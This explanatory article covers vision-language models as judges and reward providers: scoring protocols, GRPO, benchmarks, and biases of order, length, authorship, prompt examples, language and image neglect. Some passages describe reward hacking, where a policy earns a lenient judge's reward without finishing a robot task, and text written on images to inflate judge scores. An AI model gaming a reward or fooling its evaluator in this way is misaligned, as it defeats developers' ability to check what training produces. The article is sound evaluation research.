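# Vision-language models as judges and reward providers: biases, adversarial weaknesses and how to examine a judge before relying on it

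## How a vision-language model comes to hand out rewards

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video along with text and produces text. Most people encounter VLMs as chatbots that describe photographs or read charts. Developers also use them as judges, which score what other systems produce, such as a picture from an image generator, another model's answer to a question about a photograph, or a video of a robot trying to close a drawer. When another model is trained to raise the judge's scores, the judge becomes a reward provider, and researchers call the model in training the policy.

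### From pixels to a verdict

Most current VLMs have three parts. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes them for a family of open models from Alibaba that much of the research on judges uses. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network then compresses every two-by-two block of these lists into one visual token, in the same format that the third part, a large language model, uses for pieces of words. In the previous Qwen generation, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the visual tokens enter the language model's context like any other token, so picture and text form one sequence.

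The image takes up a few hundred positions in that sequence. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of how to reduce the number of visual tokens, reports 300 per image for Qwen3-VL-8B in its tests, 391 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 729 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The judge can only notice details of the image that these tokens preserve.

The language model then computes a probability for every possible next token, given the sequence so far. In ordinary use, the system picks one token after another and shows the resulting text. Developers with access to the probabilities can also use them directly as a score.

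### Four scoring protocols

A scoring protocol is the way a developer gets a verdict from the judge. Suppose an image generator receives the prompt "a red mug on a wooden desk, with no spoon" and returns a picture of a red mug on a wooden desk, with a spoon in the mug. Developers use the protocols below, but the scores for this picture are invented.

The shortest protocol uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) put the whole prompt into a fixed question that asks whether the figure shows the text. The mug might get 0.3. The method needs only one pass through the model and gives a finely graded score, but you can't tell from the score that the spoon is the problem. Variants use different wording. For example, *TOPReward* (2026) gives the model a robot video with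 the statement that it completes a given task, and uses the probability of "True".

Sub-questions make the verdict easier to inspect. In *TIFA* (2023), software generates questions from the prompt, each with an expected answer. A VLM answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. For the mug, the questions could be "Is there a mug?", "Is it red?", "Is the desk wooden?" and "Is there a spoon?", with "no" expected for the last. The faulty picture, which includes a spoon, matches on three of four and scores 0.75. Some later methods simplified this by expecting "yes" every time. The faulty picture then scores 1.0, and a correct picture without a spoon gets 0.75. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure on a benchmark of captions with negations, using Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. A rule that always expects "yes" reached 19% accuracy, below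 chance. Accuracy rose to 88% with a rule that compared each answer from the image with the answer the same model gave from the caption alone.

In direct rating, the judge gives a grade. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the common scale of 1 to 5. With a prompt in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), the judge gives an answer about an image an overall rating from 1 to 10, using accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance as criteria. Whole numbers are coarse, so the mug might get a 3 along with many other pictures. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, get finer scores by averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge puts probability 0.1 on grade 2, 0.6 on grade 3 and 0.3 on grade 4, the score is 3.2. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) replaces the layer that produces text with one that outputs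 a single number.

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. It might see the mug with the spoon next to an orange mug without one, and have to weigh an unwanted object against a wrong colour. This method cannot score a picture on its own (*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, 2026). The judge may also favour whichever picture comes first. The usual precaution is a position swap, in which the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With more than two pictures, a picture's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

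*Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on the probability the VLM assigns to the original prompt when the image is in its context, without asking the VLM a question.

The protocol affects the verdict even when the model stays the same. Ramos and colleagues ran several protocols on Qwen3.5-27B with the same images and compared the scores with human ratings. On the GenAI-Bench benchmark, the probability of "yes" for the whole prompt had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings, compared with 0.55 for sub-questions with a fixed "yes". On TIFA160, sub-questions did slightly better, at 0.76 against 0.74. A claim that a VLM is a good judge is therefore incomplete without the protocol and the test material.

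### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning the policy produces outputs, each output earns a reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. Much of the current work on images uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each input the policy produces a group of outputs, the judge scores them all, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of its group. The result is the advantage, a signed number that sets the direction and strength of the push:

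Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the score of output i, μ is the mean score of the group and σ is its standard deviation.

If four responses score 4, 3, 3 and 2, their mean is 3 and the differences from it are +1, 0, 0 and −1. *MIRL* (2026) defines σ as the square root of the average squared difference, which here is √(2/4), or about 0.71. Dividing each difference by σ gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Software that divides by three instead of four under the root gets ±1.22 for the first and last. The update makes the first response more probable and the last one less probable, and the middle two do not contribute to this change. Many versions of GRPO also limit how far one update can move the policy.

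Because only comparisons within the group count, a judge that overrates every response by the same amount does no damage. Raising every score by one point, to 5, 4, 4 and 3, leaves the advantages unchanged. But if the judge misreads only the worst response and gives it a 5 instead of a 2, the advantages become about +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 and +1.51, and training most strongly reinforces the response that deserved the lowest score.

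Dividing by σ also discards the size of the gaps. Scores of 3.02, 3.01, 3.01 and 3.00 again yield +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although differences that small may be noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and replace the scores with win rates from pairwise choices, which are more spread out. Xu and colleagues favour absolute grades. They trained one judge to reproduce human grades and another to score the picture people preferred in a pair above the other one. The first led to better-looking pictures when each was used as a reward. This is compatible with the *Pref-GRPO* finding, since both judges gave each picture its own score and differed in how they had learned to score. Xu and colleagues also base their comparison on sample images, which are weak evidence for a general rule.

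### Why judges took over from raters and text metrics

Reinforcement learning needs more scores than people can supply during a training run. Huang and colleagues trained an image generator for 380 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 images per prompt, which makes 194,560 images to score in one run. By comparison, GenAI-Bench, Lin and colleagues' benchmark for image and video generators, came with just over 15,000 human ratings. One way to address the shortage is to collect human preferences once and train a scoring model on them, but the collection has to be large. HPSv3, a scoring model of this type, was trained on 1.17 million comparisons. In robotics, according to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), the choice has been between people who label every attempt by hand and reward formulas that engineers write and tune by trial and error.

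Simple automatic metrics have a different weakness. Metrics that compare words penalise correct answers in unexpected phrasing. If the gold response (the answer a dataset treats as correct) is "two", an exact match rejects "there are 2 cats". The Qwen team gives this as a reason to use judge models in training. For images, the standard metric was CLIPScore, which turns the image and the prompt into one vector each and measures how similar the vectors' directions are. Lin and colleagues note that its text encoder can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse.

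The Qwen team still uses fixed rules wherever a program can check the answer, because a clear rule gives a policy less to exploit than a learned judge does.

### The first judges, 2023 to 2024

The early studies are now of historical interest, since developers have replaced the models in them several times. TIFA introduced its sub-questions in March 2023. In February 2024, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested VLMs as general judges of answers about images, using material from 14 datasets and comparing the models' judgments with human annotations. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, matched the human choice in 77% of pairs excluding ties and 64% including them. Its direct ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.49. Google's Gemini of the time rated most answers about 4 out of 5 and rarely gave a 1 or a 2. In April 2024, Lin and colleagues introduced the use of the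 probability of "yes" as a score.

Ramos and colleagues kept that protocol but replaced its 2024 model with the small Qwen3-VL-4B, and the rank correlation with human ratings on GenAI-Bench rose from 0.55 to 0.63.

### Where judges hand out rewards today

Image generation is the most visible use of VLM rewards. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs to grade how well a picture follows its prompt, how good it looks and how convincing its portraits are, and trained the generator on the combined rewards. Another judge graded edits to existing images. After the full training procedure, the generator's rating in a public arena of head-to-head comparisons was 78 points higher for new images and 93 points higher for edits.

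Judges for visual question answering differ in the inputs they receive. The reward prompt in *Vero* (2026) states that the judge will not receive the image and should treat the gold response as the truth about anything visual, so an error in the gold response becomes an error in the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a large Qwen model to check each response against separate written criteria, prepared in advance for about 50,000 examples.

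*Beyond Majority Vote* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) trains a policy without gold responses to the training questions. Its judge takes the image and a proposed answer and outputs the odds of "yes" against "no". A simpler method is to reward whichever answer the policy gives most often. On one photograph of a hummingbird, the policy answered "bird" in 21 of 32 tries and "hummingbird" in 4. After training on the vote alone it answered "bird" every time, but when the judge's score was combined with the vote it learned to answer "hummingbird" every time. Across ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, accuracy was 26.2% before training, 16.2% after training on the vote and 36.9% with the judge. The judge had the advantage of having learned from labelled images in other datasets.

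Robotics researchers use judges to score recorded attempts. Lee and colleagues give the judge a recording of a whole attempt, and it grades progress from 1 to 5. They found that the more accurate a judge was on held-out recordings, the better the policy trained with its rewards, with a correlation of 0.83. This is some of the most direct evidence that testing a judge's accuracy before training is worth the effort, though it comes from three tasks in one simulator.

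### The vocabulary of error

When a judge either accepts or rejects an output, two rates describe its mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong or failed outputs that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct or successful outputs that it rejects. The two should be reported separately because one kind of mistake can harm training far more than the other. For example, a robot early in training might succeed in 20 of 1,000 attempts. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5% would accept 98 failures and 19 successes, so more than four in five rewards would go to failed attempts.

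Random errors go in both directions, and much of their effect cancels over many groups of outputs. A bias is an error that tends to go in one direction, so it pushes the policy the same way each time it recurs. *D&A* (2026) reports that VLMs show a "success bias" when simply prompted to judge a robot's attempt.

Someone can also cause an error on purpose with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to alter the judge's verdict but not the thing judged. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote the generation prompt across the picture, and all eight judges they tested gave higher scores. Writing "with no spoon" across the mug picture, for example, could raise its score even though the spoon would still be in the mug.

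Reward hacking means that a policy earns more reward without doing the intended task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two functions: the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy that stands in for it during training. Hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. To detect this, developers need to check the reward against an oracle, which is a better but more expensive measure of success. The oracle can be a simulator's record of whether the part is in place, or a careful human inspection. It can be imperfect, as long as it is clearly better than the judge.

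### Errors that training seeks out

A judge with the same error rates poses different risks as an evaluator and as a reward provider. Someone who uses a faulty judge to compare image generators may pick the wrong one, but the judge's errors don't change the generators. When the judge provides rewards, training optimises the policy to exploit those errors. The policy tries many outputs, the judge scores some of them too generously, and the update makes those more probable in the next round. This happens even if the policy has no intent to deceive and no knowledge of the judge.

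In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an off-the-shelf VLM judging a simulated nut-assembly task often reported success before the robot had finished. A policy trained only on these verdicts collected more and more reward but never completed the task. Error rates measured before training can therefore understate the judge's errors during training, because training moves the policy towards outputs that may be rare or absent in the test set.

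## Checking a judge against human labels and for order, length and authorship effects

Before training starts, a developer can compare the judge's verdicts with those of people on outputs from the intended task. Repeating the comparison with small changes to the presentation shows whether the judge responds to features unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first.

### Running the comparison

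The outputs should come from the policy that will be trained, on the kinds of input it will receive during training. At least two people mark each output as acceptable or not, without seeing the judge's verdict. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) did this for a judge of answers about videos in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

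If people disagree about many outputs, the judge has no clear standard to meet. The raw share of agreement is too flattering a measure, because two people who accept most outputs will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person says yes. A κ of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. Ahmad and colleagues' annotators agreed on 85% of the answers from the NExT-QA dataset. Chance alone would have produced about 51%, so κ is 0.69.

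The developer then runs the judge with the prompt and scoring protocol planned for training, and counts errors on good and bad outputs separately. On 100 outputs of each kind, a judge that accepts 40 bad ones and rejects no good ones is as accurate as a judge that accepts 20 bad ones and rejects 20 good ones, but it gives twice as many undeserved rewards. If the sample contains few bad outputs, the estimate of the false acceptance rate is based on very few cases, so it is worth adding more bad outputs.

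### Swapping the order

When a judge chooses between two outputs, the next step is to have it judge every pair again with the order swapped. This isolates the position effect, a tendency to choose an output because of where it appears.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It chooses the better output both times in 60 pairs and the worse output both times in 15. In 20 pairs it chooses whichever output comes first, and in 5 whichever comes second. Its accuracy over both orders is 72.5%, and its verdict flips in 25% of pairs. Flips alone don't prove a position effect, since a judge that picked at random between near-equal outputs would flip too. But random flips would favor each position about equally often, so the 20-to-5 split suggests a bias toward the first output.

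*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) defines the order effect as the difference in a judge's accuracy between the original and the reversed order. This measure only works if most of the better answers are in the same position in the original order. If they are evenly split between the two positions, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders, and the difference is zero.

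Stronger judges change their verdicts less often when the order of the answers is swapped. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight text-only judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of pairs after a swap. The judges from the Chinese developer MiniMax did so in 12% to 15%, with the newest at the upper end (14.7%).

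A simple fix for order effects is to run both orders every time and treat a flipped pair as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and yields no usable preference on the flipped pairs. Repeating the same question helps little. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) took a majority vote over nine judgments in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* and gained about one percentage point with GPT and Gemini models and nothing with Qwen3-VL.

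### What the public benchmarks contain

General benchmarks supply labelled pairs, so they are a quick way to shortlist judges. The judge receives a prompt and two outputs, and its score is the share of pairs in which it picks the output labelled better.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* from hard cases. They had four small VLMs judge a large pool of answer pairs and kept the pairs that all four got wrong. After people checked the labels, 932 pairs remained, most of them about hallucination, meaning statements about things that are not in the image. Another 318 pairs test reasoning. This selection explains why some scores are below the 50% that guessing would earn. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used for the selection, scored 28.3%. Google's Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs from the same mix of tasks.

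*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a wider range: correctness, preference, expert knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Three annotators compared each pair of long general answers, and the team dropped pairs without a clear winner. For knowledge and mathematics, the team sampled ten answers from a single model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, so that a judge could not identify the correct answer by its style.

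Its successor, by Hu and colleagues, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing mixed text and images, and reasoning about images. For the three generation tasks, nine VLMs first voted on every pair in both orders. The team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the votes agreed, gave the remaining pairs to three annotators, and kept about half of the pairs they reviewed. The annotators agreed on 95.6% of the pairs that were kept. Since the team had picked these pairs partly for agreement, people would probably agree less on an ordinary sample. The first filter also removed pairs on which nearly all nine VLMs made the same mistake, so errors that current judges share are largely missing from the benchmark.

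*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested judges of generated images on prompt-following, safety, visual quality and demographic bias. In the bias test, the judge rates how likely the person in a picture is to have a certain occupation, and the rating should not change with the person's age, race or gender. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on average, but small scoring models built on CLIP beat open VLMs on prompt-following and visual quality. In a later test on Hu and colleagues' image-generation pairs, the open Qwen3-VL-32B beat the best CLIP-based scorer, 64.1% to 58.6%.

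The table gives overall scores for the three benchmarks of general judging. The later scores come from Laskar and colleagues for GPT-5, from *Learning What Matters* (2026) for Skywork-VL Reward, and from *MSRL* (2026) for R1-Reward, another small model trained as a judge.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Agreement between people | Best score at release | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | mean κ of 0.70 on 100 pairs | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 67.2% (2024) | GPT-5, 81.7%; Skywork-VL Reward, 73.0% |
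| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | disputed pairs dropped | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72% (early 2025) | R1-Reward, 80.0% (category average) |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | 95.6% on generation tasks, after filtering | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.3%; GPT-5, 72.2%; Qwen3-VL-32B, 64.6% | |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are both from 2025, so current models may well do better. GPT-4o, which many researchers have used as their standard judge, scored only 59.7% on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

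### What an average accuracy leaves out

A model's rank on VL-RewardBench can depend on the averaging method. Three in five pairs are about hallucination, so that category dominates the overall score, while the mean of the three category scores weights the categories equally. Skywork-VL Reward has an overall score of 73.0% and a category mean of 68.8%. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports 65.8% and 70.0% for its own model, which puts it well behind Skywork-VL Reward on the overall score but slightly ahead on the category mean.

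A more important difference is whether the two outputs come from the same model. GRPO compares outputs of a single policy, which tend to resemble one another, so a judge's agreement with humans on same-model pairs is the better guide to how it will do in training. Many benchmark pairs come from two different models, which makes the choice easier. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro matched the human choice in 79.7% of pairs when the images came from different generators and 70.4% when they came from the same one. For the best judges on the three generation tasks, this difference was mostly between 5 and 13 points.

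Average accuracy can also hide a strong bias, such as a preference for answers with pictures. On reasoning tasks, where some answers include pictures and others are text only, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 70.2%. It was 88.2% on pairs where only the better answer contained a picture, but 38.9% on pairs where only the worse answer did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same bias, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points. Accuracy also varies by subtask. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 84.6% on image edits that involve a lot of text and 68.5% on edits that combine several images.

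Ties also complicate the evaluation of judges that score one output at a time. On *MJ-Bench* pairs with a distorted or blurred image, the original CLIP model was right 34.4% of the time with ties included and 68.4% without them. A judge that often gives equal scores may look accurate when ties are excluded but provide little signal in training.

Finally, training usually involves more than two outputs at once. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks use only pairs, and introduces one in which people ranked eight answers to each of 240 prompts.

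### Whether benchmark rank predicts a useful reward

Researchers usually test this with best-of-N selection, which takes much less compute than training. A policy produces N outputs for each prompt, the judge picks one, and researchers score the picks with a more reliable measure.

Prompted judges that score higher on benchmarks have tended to give better results in use. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges choose among eight answers to exam questions. A judge's VL-RewardBench accuracy and the improvement it brought correlated at 0.95 and 0.91 for the two policies tested. With GPT-4o choosing, the accuracy of one small VLM rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 on all their tasks with seven judges. Chen, Du and colleagues trained an image generator on feedback from each of several judges, and people's ranking of the resulting generators broadly matched the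 benchmark's ranking of the judges. The *RoboReward* results on robot training show a similar pattern.

Other results are less reassuring. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small scoring layers on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL. Two of these scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench without its safety questions, but 72.0% and 78.4% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench. They trained another layer on the policy's own outputs, which an automatic check for absent objects had sorted into right and wrong. It scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while layers trained on edited web captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. Yet it was the only one of the three that chose better captions than the policy wrote by default, cutting the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 percentage points. The same check supplied the training labels and measured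 the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

*ViLBench* (2025) also reports that a stronger VLM does not necessarily give better rewards. For text models, *RewardBench 2* observes that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought matching progress in their use.

These findings are compatible. The prompted judges in the encouraging studies ranged from weak to very strong, and differences that large show up on almost any test. Among judges with similar scores, the benchmark's usefulness depends on whether the errors it contains resemble the policy's. It makes sense to rule out weak judges with a benchmark and then, as Li, Fan and colleagues recommend, test how well each remaining candidate picks the best of the policy's own outputs. This is still a mild test, because best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged.

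### Length

A length effect is a preference for longer outputs regardless of their quality. Laskar and colleagues test for it by checking whether the judge prefers a longer answer that is wrong. Yang and colleagues add harmless filler to an answer and check whether the verdict changes. Their measure of the effect was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. As with order, the effect is smaller in better judges but still present.

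Benchmark designers try to balance answer length. In VL-RewardBench, the better answer is longer about as often as it is shorter, so a judge gains nothing overall by always picking the longer one. Individual categories can still favor one length. On the safety questions of Multimodal RewardBench, Li, Fan and colleagues' scoring layer got 99.8% when built on a 2-billion-parameter model and 18.7% when built on an 8-billion-parameter one. The gap arose because the two versions had learned opposite length preferences, so the 99.8% is not evidence that the scoring layer judges safety well.

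A developer can test the judge on pairs of similar length. Li, Wei and colleagues allowed a length difference of at most 10% in their reasoning pairs. The developer can also simply tell the judge in the prompt to disregard padding. Neither step shows how the judge treats pairs of unequal length, where the longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete. For those pairs, the developer can compare how often the judge picks the longer answer with how often people do.

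### Authorship

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own output over another model's. It matters when a judge compares models from different developers, and when the policy and the judge are versions of the same model.

A judge's high rate of choosing its own answers is weak evidence of self-preference, because those answers may be better. Suppose people prefer a model's answers in 60% of pairs, and the same model, acting as judge, chooses them in 70%. At most, the extra 10 points need explaining. The problem is worse when the only standard is a gold response, because the judge's own answer may be more accurate or complete, and the test would then count a correct choice as bias.

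For the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o and two other models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o drafted the labels, which people then checked. GPT-4o was also one of the judges tested. It scored 70.5% on these pairs, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 64.2%, although Gemini did better in both other categories. GPT-4o may have been the better judge of reasoning, or it may have benefited from familiar answers or from its own influence on the labels, and the scores aren't enough to determine which.

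Several designs can separate a judge's preference for its own answers from differences in quality. One is to have people compare the judge's answers with another model's without knowing who wrote them, and keep only the pairs where they preferred the other model's answer. If the judge picks its own answers in these pairs more often than an equally accurate judge from another developer picks them, quality is no longer a good explanation. The second judge is essential because many judges may like the same polished style.

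Another design removes authorship as a factor by taking both answers from one model, as Yasunaga and colleagues did for knowledge and mathematics. This measures judging ability without self-preference. Judges are less accurate on such pairs, but the drop does not measure self-preference on pairs from different models. Hu and colleagues found the drop with every top judge on the generation tasks and attributed it to the smaller differences between outputs.

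The tightest way to control for author, length and style is to change one fact in a single answer. Li, Fan and colleagues, for example, turn "two brown horses beside a red fence" into a caption with a blue fence. To measure self-preference, a developer could plant the same error in the judge's own answer and in another model's, and compare how often the judge catches it. Li, Fan and colleagues also trained a scoring layer without this control, to rank human captions above the policy's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance, and consistently chose captions with more hallucinations, apparently because it had learned to recognise the writer.

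Using a judge from a different model family than the policy is an easy way to remove the most direct source of self-preference, but it does not make the judge's errors independent of the policy's. Yang and colleagues found that even text judges from different families made overlapping mistakes when they shared a prompt.

### Examples in the judge's prompt

Developers often include a few worked examples with verdicts in the judge's prompt. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts in these examples matters. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, takes only text as input and compares a video model's answer with the gold response. For each dataset, they kept the same 200 answers and changed only the four examples in the prompt. The error rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

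| Dataset | "Yes" verdicts among four examples | Judge accepts | People accept | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 38% | 27% |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 46% | 37% |
| NExT-QA | 2 (other examples) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 38% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 76% | 6% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 42% | 24% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 48% | 31% |
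| MSVD-QA | 2 (other examples) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 44% | 21% |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 71% | 10% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was about 30 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and about 20 points higher on MSVD-QA. Three "no" examples did not cause a comparable drop. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this bias, because on NExT-QA it was 63.5% with the "yes"-heavy examples, between the 59.0% and 65.5% of the two balanced sets. Detecting the bias requires counting wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

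Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans slightly towards "yes", so mostly "yes" examples tip many borderline answers into acceptance, while mostly "no" examples must first overcome that lean. They did not record the probabilities that would confirm this. They also tested only one "yes"-heavy set of examples, which they used on both datasets and which had a different mix of question types from the other sets. A smaller experiment with one example per prompt supports their explanation. Acceptance was 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA when the example's verdict was "yes". The effect remains untested in judges that look at images, and on ratings and pairwise choices.

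The fix is to use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples and to average over several sets. The choice of example also matters a lot, apart from its verdict. When the video model and the judge shared one example, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% over five different examples. Balancing removes the inflation, but the judge's κ with the human verdicts stayed between 0.17 and 0.36, far below the 0.69 between the two annotators.

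### Language

Most tests of VLM judges use English. Laskar and colleagues translated VL-RewardBench and a set of chart questions into 24 other languages and tested 22 models on the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 60,000. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly rejected an English description of a dog tied to a bench because it mentioned an inscription that wasn't in the image. Given the same answers in French, it chose the description with the invented inscription and praised its detail.

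GPT-5, the best judge on the translated VL-RewardBench, scored almost as well in Kazakh (80.6%), the language with the fewest resources in the test, as in English (81.7%). Scores varied more across languages for weaker judges. Claude 4.5 Haiku ranged from 51.9% in Kazakh to 58.7% in Greek, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 35.8% in Arabic to 42.8% in Indonesian. GPT-5 Nano scored lower in English (71.2%) than on average (73.2%). Laskar and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if their software could not read it, so some of the variation may reflect badly formatted replies. They also found that a model's size and design poorly predicted how well it performed in other languages.

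A developer therefore has to test the judge in each language the policy will use. Translating existing labelled pairs is an easy way to do this, although translated questions may differ from those that native speakers would ask. Where a judge does poorly, Laskar and colleagues report noticeable gains from having it reason before the verdict and from extra training on multilingual judgments. Pairwise accuracy can miss excessive leniency, because a judge that is equally lenient towards both answers in a pair can still pick the right one. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites research on text judges that found more lenient ratings in languages with fewer resources, so the developer should also check the false acceptance rate in every language.

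## Checking whether the judge looks at the image

Order, length and authorship also sway text-only judges. A VLM judge can also fail by favoring an answer for its wording when the image contradicts it. Suppose a photo shows an airliner too distant for its model to be identified. One answer calls it a commercial airliner, and another calls it a Boeing 747 and adds details about that model. The photo supports only the cautious answer, but many judges choose the detailed one because it sounds more helpful.

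Four studies from 2026 measure this tendency, and each defines it differently. Their tests remove or swap the image, sort answers by level of detail, plant a visual error in a correct answer, or add an explanation without changing the answer. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Removing or swapping the image

The most direct test is to remove the image and see whether the verdict changes. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models rate answers about images on a scale of 1 to 10, then changed part of the input and had the models rate the same answers again. The 1,804 samples draw on 29 benchmarks and include photos, charts, documents, screenshots and exam problems. *MM-JudgeBias* uses the term "compositional bias" for a judge's failure to take the image, the question and the answer into account together, and divides it into nine types, one for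 each change in the table.

| Change to the input | What the rating should do | Mean score of all judges (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | fall | 0.287 |
| Question deleted | fall | 0.317 |
| Black image and question deleted | fall | 0.547 |
| Question from another sample | fall | 0.976 |
| Image from another sample | fall | 0.516 |
| Detailed caption of the image added to the question | stay the same | 0.856 |
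| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | stay the same | 0.905 |
| Harmless visual changes to the image | stay the same | 0.835 |
| Keywords or the question written on the image | stay the same | 0.874 |

The scores come from two metrics. Where the rating should fall, Lee, Park and Im use bias deviation (BD), and where it should stay the same, they use bias conformity (BC):

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

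BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Here y is the original rating and ŷ is the new one. If a rating falls from 9 to 3, it drops by 6 of the 8 points available, so BD is 0.75. If a rating that should stay at 7 falls to 6, it moves by 1 of a possible 6 points, so BC is 0.83. BD leaves out answers whose original rating was the lowest.

With a black image, ratings fell on average only 29% of the way to the minimum. The figure was 91% for Gemini 3 Pro and 68% for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, but 19% for GPT-5.1 and 8% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Judges reacted to an unrelated question almost every time but far less to an unrelated image. Comparing a question with an answer requires only reading, so the judges' weakness seems to be checking text against an image.

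A model's general ability and size predict this skill poorly. On swapped images, GPT-5.1 scored 0.296, while the small Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 0.622. LLaVA-Critic, which was trained specifically to judge, scored 0.452 with 7 billion parameters and 0.250 with 72 billion. The benchmark's overall average is hard to interpret because it mixes the two metrics. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would score 0 on BD and 1 on BC, for an average of 0.44. The judges tested averaged between 0.54 and 0.87.

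A judge may have no sensible rating to give when the image is black, so Lee, Park and Im let three judges answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for 17% of the samples, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B for 7%. Their overall scores on the remaining samples were slightly lower than before, so the forced rating does not explain the bias. But excluding the "N/A" replies also removes cases in which the judge detected a problem. Developers can use these replies as a partial safeguard by giving no reward when a judge answers "N/A".

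### The pull of a more detailed answer

In pairwise choices, the equivalent test compares a judge's accuracy with and without the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found small differences. On Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, GPT-4o matched the human choice in 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. Among six judges, the image raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did 1 point better without it on the 2024 benchmark.

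These figures need a correction for guessing, which would produce 50% on pairs. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses this formula for models that answer questions:

share kept without the image = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

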